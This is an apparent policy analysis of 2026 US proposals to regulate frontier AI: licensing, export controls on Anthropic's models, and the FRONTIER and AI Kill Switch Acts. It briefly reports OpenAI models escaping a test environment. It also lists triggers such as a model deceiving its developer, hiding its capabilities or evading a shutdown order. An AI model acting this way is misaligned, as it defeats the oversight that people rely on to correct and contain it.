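Representative Josh Gottheimer, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA, objected to Executive Order 14409 on the day Trump signed it. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, Gottheimer (2026) wrote that the order's voluntary nature "lacks real teeth". He wanted developers to share dangerous models with the government and critical infrastructure operators before release. On 18 September, he and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to give the NSA full access before release, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security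 Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. The agency would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

This would go further than the voluntary, cyber-only review in the June order, but the bill that Mills describes is again a compulsory review. Access lets the NSA learn what a model can do, but a statute would still have to specify who may stop the release and on what grounds. Without the power to stop a release, officials who found something alarming would have to persuade the developer or use export controls, as they did in June.

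Sexton's proposal for Third Way includes the power to refuse approval. Its most persuasive argument is that the government already has a veto in practice and uses it without rules. Officials restricted Fable without systematically comparing models, and they did not restrict GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable. Even a company that dislikes regulation may prefer approval under a statute to sudden orders under export law. Anthropic asked for a statutory process on the day of the directive. The argument will not convince someone who thinks the government should have neither power.

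Sexton would have either CAISI or government-licensed private auditors decide before launch whether a model is safe to release. Sexton complains that the FRONTIER Act provides for oversight but never requires anyone to make that decision. CAISI's budget is $15 million, which Sexton considers far too small for the job; CAISI would need at least $100 million a year.

In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were drafting a bill on catastrophic AI risk (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), and the draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Representative Ro Khanna called for certification of new models and a new federal agency. On 16 September, a diverse group of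 organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards and more examination of models before deployment, though they did not specifically ask for a licence (ARI, 2026). By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### Medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants

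Supporters of approval often compare AI with industries in which companies already need permission. Anderljung and colleagues mention medicines, air travel, power generation and banking, and Sexton adds cars. These comparisons show that governments can require approval without destroying an industry. They also suggest that a regulator knows what to measure, and AI fits the comparison least well on this point.

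Cars are a poor example of government approval before release, because American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The safety regulator tests some cars after they go on sale and can order a recall, but it doesn't approve each new car model. Regulating AI like car safety would mean published standards and recalls rather than licensing.

Before the US Food and Drug Administration approves a medicine for a stated use, the company tests it on volunteers and then on growing numbers of patients, and the agency judges whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The closest counterpart for AI is an uplift trial, in which researchers give some people a model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well they do a task related to weapons. The trial measures how much the model helps with that task, but it can't reproduce the outcome that matters,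 since nobody will let volunteers make a pathogen that could start an epidemic. Patients in a drug trial also resemble the patients who will later take the drug, whereas a few dozen students in an uplift trial are a weaker guide to the rare attacker who is skilled and determined. Finally, a medicine stays the same after approval, but users can make a model more capable with new tools and prompts.

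The Federal Aviation Administration expects airliner manufacturers to show that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, with a chance of roughly one in a billion per flying hour. Engineers calculate that figure by combining the known failure rates of parts and systems, which they can test until they break. AI developers can't do the same, because nobody can divide a model into components with known rates of dangerous behaviour, and the probability of a jailbreak changes as people looking for weaknesses learn more.

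Anderljung and colleagues draw a better comparison with aviation, using experimental aircraft. A builder needs a special certificate to fly one and must accept restrictions, such as staying away from crowded areas. The builder can then learn about the aircraft while few people are at risk. A limited release to trusted partners similarly lets a developer learn about a model, provided that the partners can keep it secure.

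Nuclear regulation is the most useful comparison, partly because it plans for deliberate attacks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plants to withstand a "design basis threat", an attacking force with specified skills and weapons, and tests them with mock attacks. An AI authority could specify an attacker in the same way, such as a biology graduate with six months and a modest budget, and assess whether the model's safeguards would hold. S. 2938 would move in this direction by requiring testers as capable as sophisticated criminals. The commission also estimates the probability of accidents, with a goal of less than one damaged core in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, but AI has no good counterpart to that calculation. Nuclear companies have also traditionally needed one permit to build a plant and another licence to run it, much like the separate development and deployment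 licences that Anderljung and colleagues discuss.

Their other example, the US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, requires most holders of a listed agent to register, checks who has access and inspects their facilities. It measures little about an agent once it is listed. An authority could supervise access to model weights in the same way, without predicting exactly what an attacker would do with them, but it would still need some basis for deciding which models to list.

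### China's approval system

China already requires developers to go through a government process before offering many AI services to the public. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this works much like a licence, because local and national officials examine the provider's test results and other documents and may test the service themselves. By the end of 2024 the regulator had listed 302 completed filings.

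A technical standard of February 2024 required providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks in five groups. The first group was violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. Others covered discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of people's rights. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer, so a provider could not pass with a model that refused everything.

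The system shows that officials can examine hundreds of AI services without stopping an industry from producing strong models. However, its main purpose is to control what the public reads, and the measures exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. None of the five groups measures how much a model would help someone make a weapon.

The Chinese test's pass mark would also be far too low for preventing catastrophe. If a chatbot gives one politically unacceptable answer in twenty, the regulator can tolerate it or order a correction. But an attacker who wants help with a pathogen can keep asking, and if each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, twenty attempts have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The Chinese test works because occasional failures are acceptable for its aims, so it is weak evidence that a government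 could run an approval system to prevent catastrophe.

### When approval would pay

Whether approval is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents and what it costs. Suppose that p is the yearly probability of a catastrophe caused with a newly released frontier model, e is the share of that probability which approval removes, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. Approval pays if

p × e × L > C,

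where C is the yearly cost of delay and administration.

These numbers are only illustrative. Ten models a year wait one month each for approval, and each month of delay costs society $190 million in lost benefits, or $1.9 billion in all. Administration costs another $100 million, the budget that Sexton wants for CAISI, so C is $2 billion. A catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and approval would prevent one in five catastrophes.

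| Yearly probability without approval | Expected loss avoided per year | Net result per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 billion | gain of $8 billion |
| 1% | $2 billion | break-even |
| 0.1% | $200 million | loss of $1.8 billion |
| 0.01% | $20 million | loss of $1.98 billion |

Two people can agree on every other number and still reach opposite conclusions about approval if one puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% and the other at 0.1%. The first should find approval well worth its cost, while the second should find that it costs ten times what it saves. Informed people do differ by this much about the risk, which helps explain why they can disagree about the same bill.

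The break-even probability also depends on the other inputs. It doubles to 2% if approval prevents only one catastrophe in ten, perhaps because many attackers would use models that the authority never sees. If instead delay and administration together cost $20 billion, it rises to 10%. A larger catastrophe lowers it. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion. With a loss of that size and the other inputs unchanged, approval would break even at a yearly probability of about one in 1,600.

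By contrast, under these assumptions, approval would cost more than it saved even if it prevented a $1 billion disaster every year. That is the minimum damage that meets the definition in California's law or the FRONTIER Act, so the economic case depends on preventing much larger disasters.

Some supporters are worried about the largest possible disaster, and the letter published by ARI calls the risks "plausibly existential". If the loss is human extinction, L is so large that the formula favours approval at almost any probability. The formula would also favour far harsher measures, including a ban on frontier models, so a supporter who wants only licensing needs some view of how likely the disaster is and how much licensing would reduce that likelihood.

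Requiring approval could even make a catastrophe more likely. This would happen if a month-long review kept defenders from using a model that finds software flaws, while attackers found the same flaws with another model.

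## The case for export controls on models

A licensing authority that refuses to approve a model keeps it from everyone, including people who would use it for defence. Export controls are meant to be more selective, leaving the model available to American and allied users while denying it to hostile governments and armed groups.

Governments already restrict exports of many dual-use technologies, meaning goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. An American company can sell a fermenter to a brewery in Ohio without a licence, but it may need one to ship a similar fermenter abroad, because the equipment can also grow dangerous bacteria. Supporters of export controls put frontier models in this category. They argue that if a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid, its developer should not be free to supply it to a foreign intelligence service, even if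 the model also has many harmless customers.

The argument for export controls is strongest when the threat is a foreign state. An American court can punish a company or a criminal at home, but it has little power over a military hacking unit abroad, so denying that unit the model may be the best the government can do. Even a delay is useful, because friendly users can spend the time repairing the flaws that the model finds. Congress has not passed any of the licensing bills, but the government can control exports without a new law because Congress gave the Commerce Department broad powers over them in 2018.

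### Terrorists and rival states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the fullest case for treating AI as a proliferation problem. Dan Hendrycks directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They think export controls on ingredients such as enriched uranium have helped keep catastrophes with weapons of mass destruction rare, and they want a similar approach to AI chips, model weights and the use of finished models.

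Hendrycks and colleagues compare model weights to weapons designs, which nobody can take back after publication. They therefore argue that developers should limit which employees can access the weights, and that governments should help vet staff and warn developers about likely thieves. For finished models, they want government experts to test the safeguards and companies to check who their customers are, much as banks do. A virologist could get help with pathogens after proving their identity and need, while someone using a new anonymous account could not.

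These measures are meant to keep advanced AI from terrorist groups and small pariah states. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect to keep it from China. They argue that protecting weights against the most capable state hackers could take years and would mean removing Chinese nationals, who make up more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. Removing them would drive that talent abroad. Between great powers, they rely on deterrence, with each side able to sabotage a project that threatened to give its rival dominance. They also see China as a possible partner, as Russia was after the Soviet collapse, when the United States helped it secure poorly guarded weapons material.

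The paper therefore supports export controls on models less than its nuclear comparisons suggest. It recommends export licences for chips, but its most restrictive proposal for models is an international ban on publishing the weights of any system as capable as an expert virologist. American export rules could not impose that ban because they exempt published material. The paper also does not favour licensing developers, since good practice changes every year and few agencies have the expertise to keep up. It would instead presume developers partly liable when someone uses their model to cause serious harm.

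Fear of terrorists and fear of rival states lead to different controls. A terrorist would most likely use a free download or a hosted service, and could be a citizen of the country where the model was made. A rival state can also steal closed weights, and it has the data centres to run them. Export law is much better suited to dealing with rival states than with terrorists.

BIS also runs export controls on chips, which work differently. AI chips are physical objects made in a few factories, so officials can count them and inspect the buildings that house them. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that chips use signal delays to work out which country they are in and shut down if they have been smuggled. Even if some chips are smuggled, the controls still limit what a buyer can do, because the buyer can't copy the chips, whereas a thief with one copy of a model's weights can make as many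 more as they like. Chip controls also apply before a model exists, so nobody has to judge how dangerous it is.

### The powers in the Export Control Reform Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main American law on dual-use exports, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Most of the controls depend on a list that gives each type of controlled item a code, called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Exporters use the code and the destination to work out whether they need a licence. BIS decides on applications after review by the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Wilful violations carry a criminal fine of up to $1 million each, and individuals can also go to prison for up to 20 years.

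Other controls depend on the user. An ordinary computer that needs no licence for most foreign buyers may need one if the exporter knows that it will go to a missile programme. BIS began sending private is-informed letters because it often has information about such buyers that the exporter lacks. A letter's licence requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it published a broader rule.

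The act also lets the department set interim controls on "emerging" technologies that are essential to national security. This matters for AI because a new capability can appear long before officials add it to the control list.

The best argument for an is-informed letter is its speed, and the drawback is the lack of outside checks. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that such letters do not need formal sign-off from the other three departments (S&P Global, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. The 2018 act calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely". A secret letter can be timely, but other developers can't read it to learn what would bring them under the same control.

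The rule on deemed exports affects AI companies more than most because so many of their researchers are foreign. The rule goes by the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. If exporting weights to China requires a licence, so does giving a Chinese engineer in San Francisco access to them, unless the rule makes an exception.

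### The control on weights of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) created a new export control entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS used computation as a rough proxy for performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule made an exception for regular permanent employees of companies based in the United States or one of 18 listed partners, who could work with the weights without a licence, whatever their nationality.

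Those companies could also keep weights in most foreign countries without applying for a licence, as long as the data centre met security standards. One of these standards guarded against slow theft by requiring the data centre to limit how fast information could leave through any interface that gave access to the weights, and to apply extra protection if someone could extract the whole model within six months.

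The list of partners included Japan, Germany and Taiwan but not India, Israel or Poland, so the presumption against everyone else made the rule much broader than a ban on supplying adversaries. BIS could defend this by arguing that weights are easy to copy and pass on, but the rule still treated companies in Poland, a NATO member, as unsuitable recipients by default.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule also covered some models that foreigners had trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Without this provision, a developer could have avoided the control by training a model in another country.

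The exemption for published weights also affected closed models. A closed model needed no licence if its training used no more computation than would be needed to match the best published model on common benchmarks. If matching that model would take 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt, even though it was over the basic threshold. This was sensible, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download its equal. But the text did not require the published model to be American, so a Chinese laboratory could have freed American weights from control by publishing a strong enough model.

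The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained its reasons for controlling model exports in the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It cited an assessment by the director of national intelligence that AI models could support advanced military uses and powerful cyberattacks, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and assist mass surveillance. The Department of Homeland Security had also concluded that AI might make weapons of mass destruction easier for states and other groups to develop. BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that provides a non-expert with protocols and troubleshooting help.

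The military and cyber reasons fit the rule much better than the biological example. A non-expert has little use for the closed weights of a giant model, and the rule did not restrict published models or ordinary online access. Specialised biological models also tend to need less computation to train. ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold. BIS gave the danger from non-experts as a reason for the rule, but the rule would mainly have hindered foreign companies and governments.

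Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). When officials wanted to restrict Anthropic's models a year later, the export control list had no usable entry for them.

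### The legal form of the June 2026 letter

Lawyers had to guess which powers the Commerce Department had used against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until news organisations obtained the letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identify the same two legal grounds: section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which deals with foreign military intelligence.

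Under section 744.22(b), BIS can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote in the letter that this risk existed, according to a Reuters report carried by iTnews as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain how such a service would get the models or what it would do with them.

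The licence requirement went far beyond that purpose. It applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The phrase "foreign person" settles the uncertainty about permanent residents. A green-card holder in California was free to use Fable, but a dentist in Denmark with no suspected link to Russian military intelligence was not.

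Officials could defend the letter's breadth on the grounds that a spy can easily open an account. A Chinese military unit could sign up through a front company in Singapore, so a control limited to China and Russia would stop only careless users. The argument is serious, but it applies to almost any online service that a foreign army might find useful. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about military intelligence. It also calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

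The interim power raised a further difficulty. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency review and public notice process that the act requires before officials identify an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether officials had evaluated them against the same standard.

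Kessler told Congress in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model, and that the government makes its own assessments through CAISI. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. The letter therefore looks like a way to enforce a voluntary scheme as well as a response to a particular danger.

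Lutnick's letter of 26 June restored Mythos 5 to selected partners and exempted foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but it did not address Fable 5. For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could lawfully use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5. When Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, he referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

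BIS had a more orderly option in 0Y521, a temporary list category that Mayer Brown points to for items that don't yet have their own entry. BIS could have published the technical features that worried it and applied the control to every model that had them. Developers would then have known which features triggered the control, and the government would have had to explain why it restricted Fable and not GPT-5.5.

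### When the weights never move

The harder legal problem is whether Anthropic had exported anything, since a foreign user of Fable receives the model's answers but not its weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things an export control might cover: the weights, particular answers, and any use of the running model.

Export controls apply most easily to weights, which are a definite item that someone can send abroad or show to a foreign colleague. But a control on Fable's weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, including researchers the company might need to repair the safeguards.

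Controlling a model's answers would address the danger most directly. Export law defines "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using certain controlled items, and those items include some tools for cyberattacks. If Fable gives a foreign user working attack code, Anthropic has arguably exported technology in that answer. The same theory does not cover a recipe or a corrected essay. Rozenshtein observes that to justify blocking every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from the rest. The two sides disputed whether the safeguards could do this. The letter did not use this theory, since it named the models themselves and no particular kind of answer.

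In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting foreigners use software on a server was not an export if the software and its underlying technology stayed where they were. In a 2016 rule it added that a chance to see technology is not a "release" unless it actually reveals the technology. Harvard Law Review draws a comparison with ordinary software, where a company may give a foreign employee in the United States the runnable version of a program without a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer could partly reconstruct the source code from it. The Commerce Department might argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, but this resembles the reconstruction that the rules already tolerate.

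In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't go that far. The bill is good evidence of this but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about what existing law allows. Even under the bill, officials would need a valid control on a model before they could control remote access to it.

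An export lawyer would therefore have had good reason to tell Anthropic in May that it could serve Fable to customers in France without a licence. The January 2025 rule also supported this advice. Its conditions for approved data centres stated that access to models through a programming interface was not prohibited, and would be prohibited only if the government restricted computing resources inside the United States in the same way.

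### Checking who the user is

Even with clear legal authority, a company would struggle to exclude only foreigners. An IP address shows roughly where someone is, unless they hide it, and a payment card shows where they bank, but neither shows nationality. The company could mistake a French student in Boston for an American, or an American on holiday in Rome for a foreigner. To apply the rule properly, it would need to check passports or immigration papers and recognise green cards and refugee status.

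Even a small error rate matters when a model has so many users. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign and the check wrongly passed one in 1,000, 100,000 foreign users would still have access. A competent intelligence service would make sure its officers were among them, using a stolen identity or a willing American.

Users are even harder to identify when they reach the model through a business. When a bank's software sends a request, the developer sees the bank's account but not the person using the software, and the request may have come from an automated agent instead. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns customers that they may have to trace every internal tool that calls a controlled model and find out which foreign employees can use it, even indirectly.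 The definition of a foreign person also includes companies incorporated abroad, so an American working for a German company could also be a problem.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest customer checks, which would be more practical than a nationality rule because they apply only to people who want dangerous capabilities, not to everyone who wants help with a spreadsheet. The checks are also a better way to judge risk. A nationality rule would give an American with a grudge access to a pathogen model and exclude a Danish hospital virologist, who is a safer user.

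### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports, including 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The banned items would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence, central government work or critical information networks.

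The draft covers models that contain restricted technology when they are deployed abroad, but not when foreigners use them through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Although the list is not final, the ministries have required advance registration for some transfers since the day the draft came out, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

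BIS drew a similar line in January 2025, when it controlled transfers of the technology but not remote use. A customer in Brazil could keep using a Chinese chatbot, but a Chinese company might need permission to install the model on a Brazilian server. The two systems may differ on open models. American export rules don't require a licence to publish weights, whereas simplified licensing for open-source exports suggests that some future Chinese releases would need one.

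Chinese officials said the draft was meant to prevent "misuse and abuse" of the technology, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). They also said it would protect national security and core technologies while keeping trade open, according to *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (China Daily, 2026). The commerce ministry called the revision routine and not directed at any country, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (Yicai Global, 2026) reported. The choice of technologies suggests that protecting China's industry and state secrets mattered more than preventing catastrophe, since solar panels are on the same list and a model trained on sensitive government data is not necessarily better at designing a pathogen.

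## The case for disclosure, audits and emergency powers instead

Licensing and export controls can both keep a model from users before anyone has shown that it is dangerous. Some legislators and researchers accept the catastrophic-risk argument but want lighter regulation. They would require developers to publish how they manage the risk, accept outside audits and report serious incidents. The government could stop a model in an emergency, but developers would not need permission before each release.

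### Why not approve every release?

One reason is that officials know less about frontier models than the companies do. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom were senior AI officials at the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that most people who can test such a model properly work in the private sector, and that companies decide release by release how much access outside evaluators get. CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and that the administration had already replaced its first choice because of his past work for Anthropic. If the government rules out people who have worked for a leading developer, it loses many of those best able to oversee one.

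The tests are also immature. Nguyen and colleagues argue that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, and that a certificate describes a model at one moment, although its developer keeps changing the model. They would certify the developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead. If a company tests each update, watches for misuse and can withdraw a model quickly, it has several chances to catch a danger that one test missed.

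Requiring approval before release delays harmless models along with dangerous ones, and the agency would have to decide which updates need new approval. An emergency power delays only the models that worry officials, who can also use evidence from real users. This works best for hosted models.

### Duties under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, sets out this approach in detail. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, and places heavier duties on richer companies. A "large" frontier developer is one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

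A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run most of the system and could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Being unable to lower them is a weakness, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If a model trained with half the threshold amount became dangerous in 2028, only Congress could bring it under the law.

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model, including the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments, by the time it deployed the model. It would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about a "critical safety incident", such as the theft of weights, loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. If an incident put lives in imminent danger, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

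Large developers would also publish a risk framework explaining which capabilities they consider dangerous, how they test for them, how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally, and how they protect its weights. An outside auditor would check every year that they had followed it. These developers would also need a current statement of their owners and contacts on file before they could develop or run a frontier model. This resembles a developer's licence, but the company would only have to file the statement and pay a fee, without needing approval from officials.

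The bill would require very large developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, but the models themselves would not need a licence. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards were good enough, and report at least every six months. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a proper fix. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct. This should attract more firms to the work, but victims could not sue a verifier that had been merely careless.

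After each report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to respond, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate. A developer that refused access or failed to report could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no fine for ignoring the verifier's advice, although later regulations might make some corrections compulsory. A company could therefore continue with a plan the verifier had found inadequate, unless the danger justified an emergency order.

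### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Under the bill, the verifier would apply an unusual standard, by which safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits over a year and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes.

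Under a definition that compares total benefits with total risk, a model with large enough benefits would pass even if its developer could halve the risk for $10 million and chose not to. The definition doesn't require another safeguard, even one that would be worth its cost. It also leaves a private firm to estimate how much a model is worth to the whole economy. Supporters can reply that a regulator who counted only the risks would have a reason to refuse almost any useful model.

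### The emergency power

Under section 8, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could apply to only some users, or only until the developer added a particular safeguard. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", which leaves much to the Secretary's judgement.

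The Secretary would start by issuing a provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the danger, that would last at most 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it.

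To restrict the model for longer, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with a full written finding. The order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times by making a new finding each time. A developer that broke an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it as arbitrary or unlawful. But until a final order was issued, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The June controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Under this bill, a provisional order of that length would have ended before Anthropic could ask a court whether the evidence justified it. The company's only hearing would have been before the Secretary who issued the order, or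 an officer chosen by the Secretary.

In other respects, the bill would have treated Anthropic better. Lutnick would have had to describe the danger with reasonable precision, state what would end the order, and send a copy to Congress within three days. Section 8 would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Export controls issued for that reason would be unenforceable. However, Lutnick's letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could argue this is a separate reason.

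The US House of Representatives referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee. In August one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, and the law firm WilmerHale predicts close attention to how companies test models before release (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

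### The June draft and the AI Kill Switch Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a broader discussion draft that two of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released in June. The draft already included published frameworks and licensed verifiers. According to *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, it relied entirely on private audits after training and gave no agency a veto over release. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

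The July bill added the emergency power and cut the time for reporting most incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. But it narrowed the verification duty to very large developers and dropped the draft's protections for employees who report violations. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the draft would have overridden state laws on model development for only three years. The FRONTIER Act's limits on state law have no end date.

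Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in the same week as the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Companies would have to build the technical means to comply. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill covers companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue and generally applies to models that used at least $100 million of computing power. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

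One trigger is conduct by a model that leads to at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. These figures are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but officials relying on this trigger would have to wait for the harm to happen. Other triggers, such as a model hiding its capabilities or evading a shutdown order, could occur earlier. The two bills would conflict if Congress passed both as drafted, because the FRONTIER Act bars emergency restrictions under any other law that doesn't expressly refer to its section 8.

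### Laws in California, New York and Europe

California nearly adopted a stricter law in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down fully, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public false confidence, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic uses, whether or not a model was used in a risky setting.

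A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which still relies on a compute threshold, so his first objection to SB 1047 applies to it too. But a poorly targeted duty to publish information does much less harm than a poorly targeted ban. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish and follow a risk framework, but it has no compulsory audit or emergency power.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The legislature passed a version that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not include the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Illinois legislators passed a similar bill in spring 2026 that would add independent audits.

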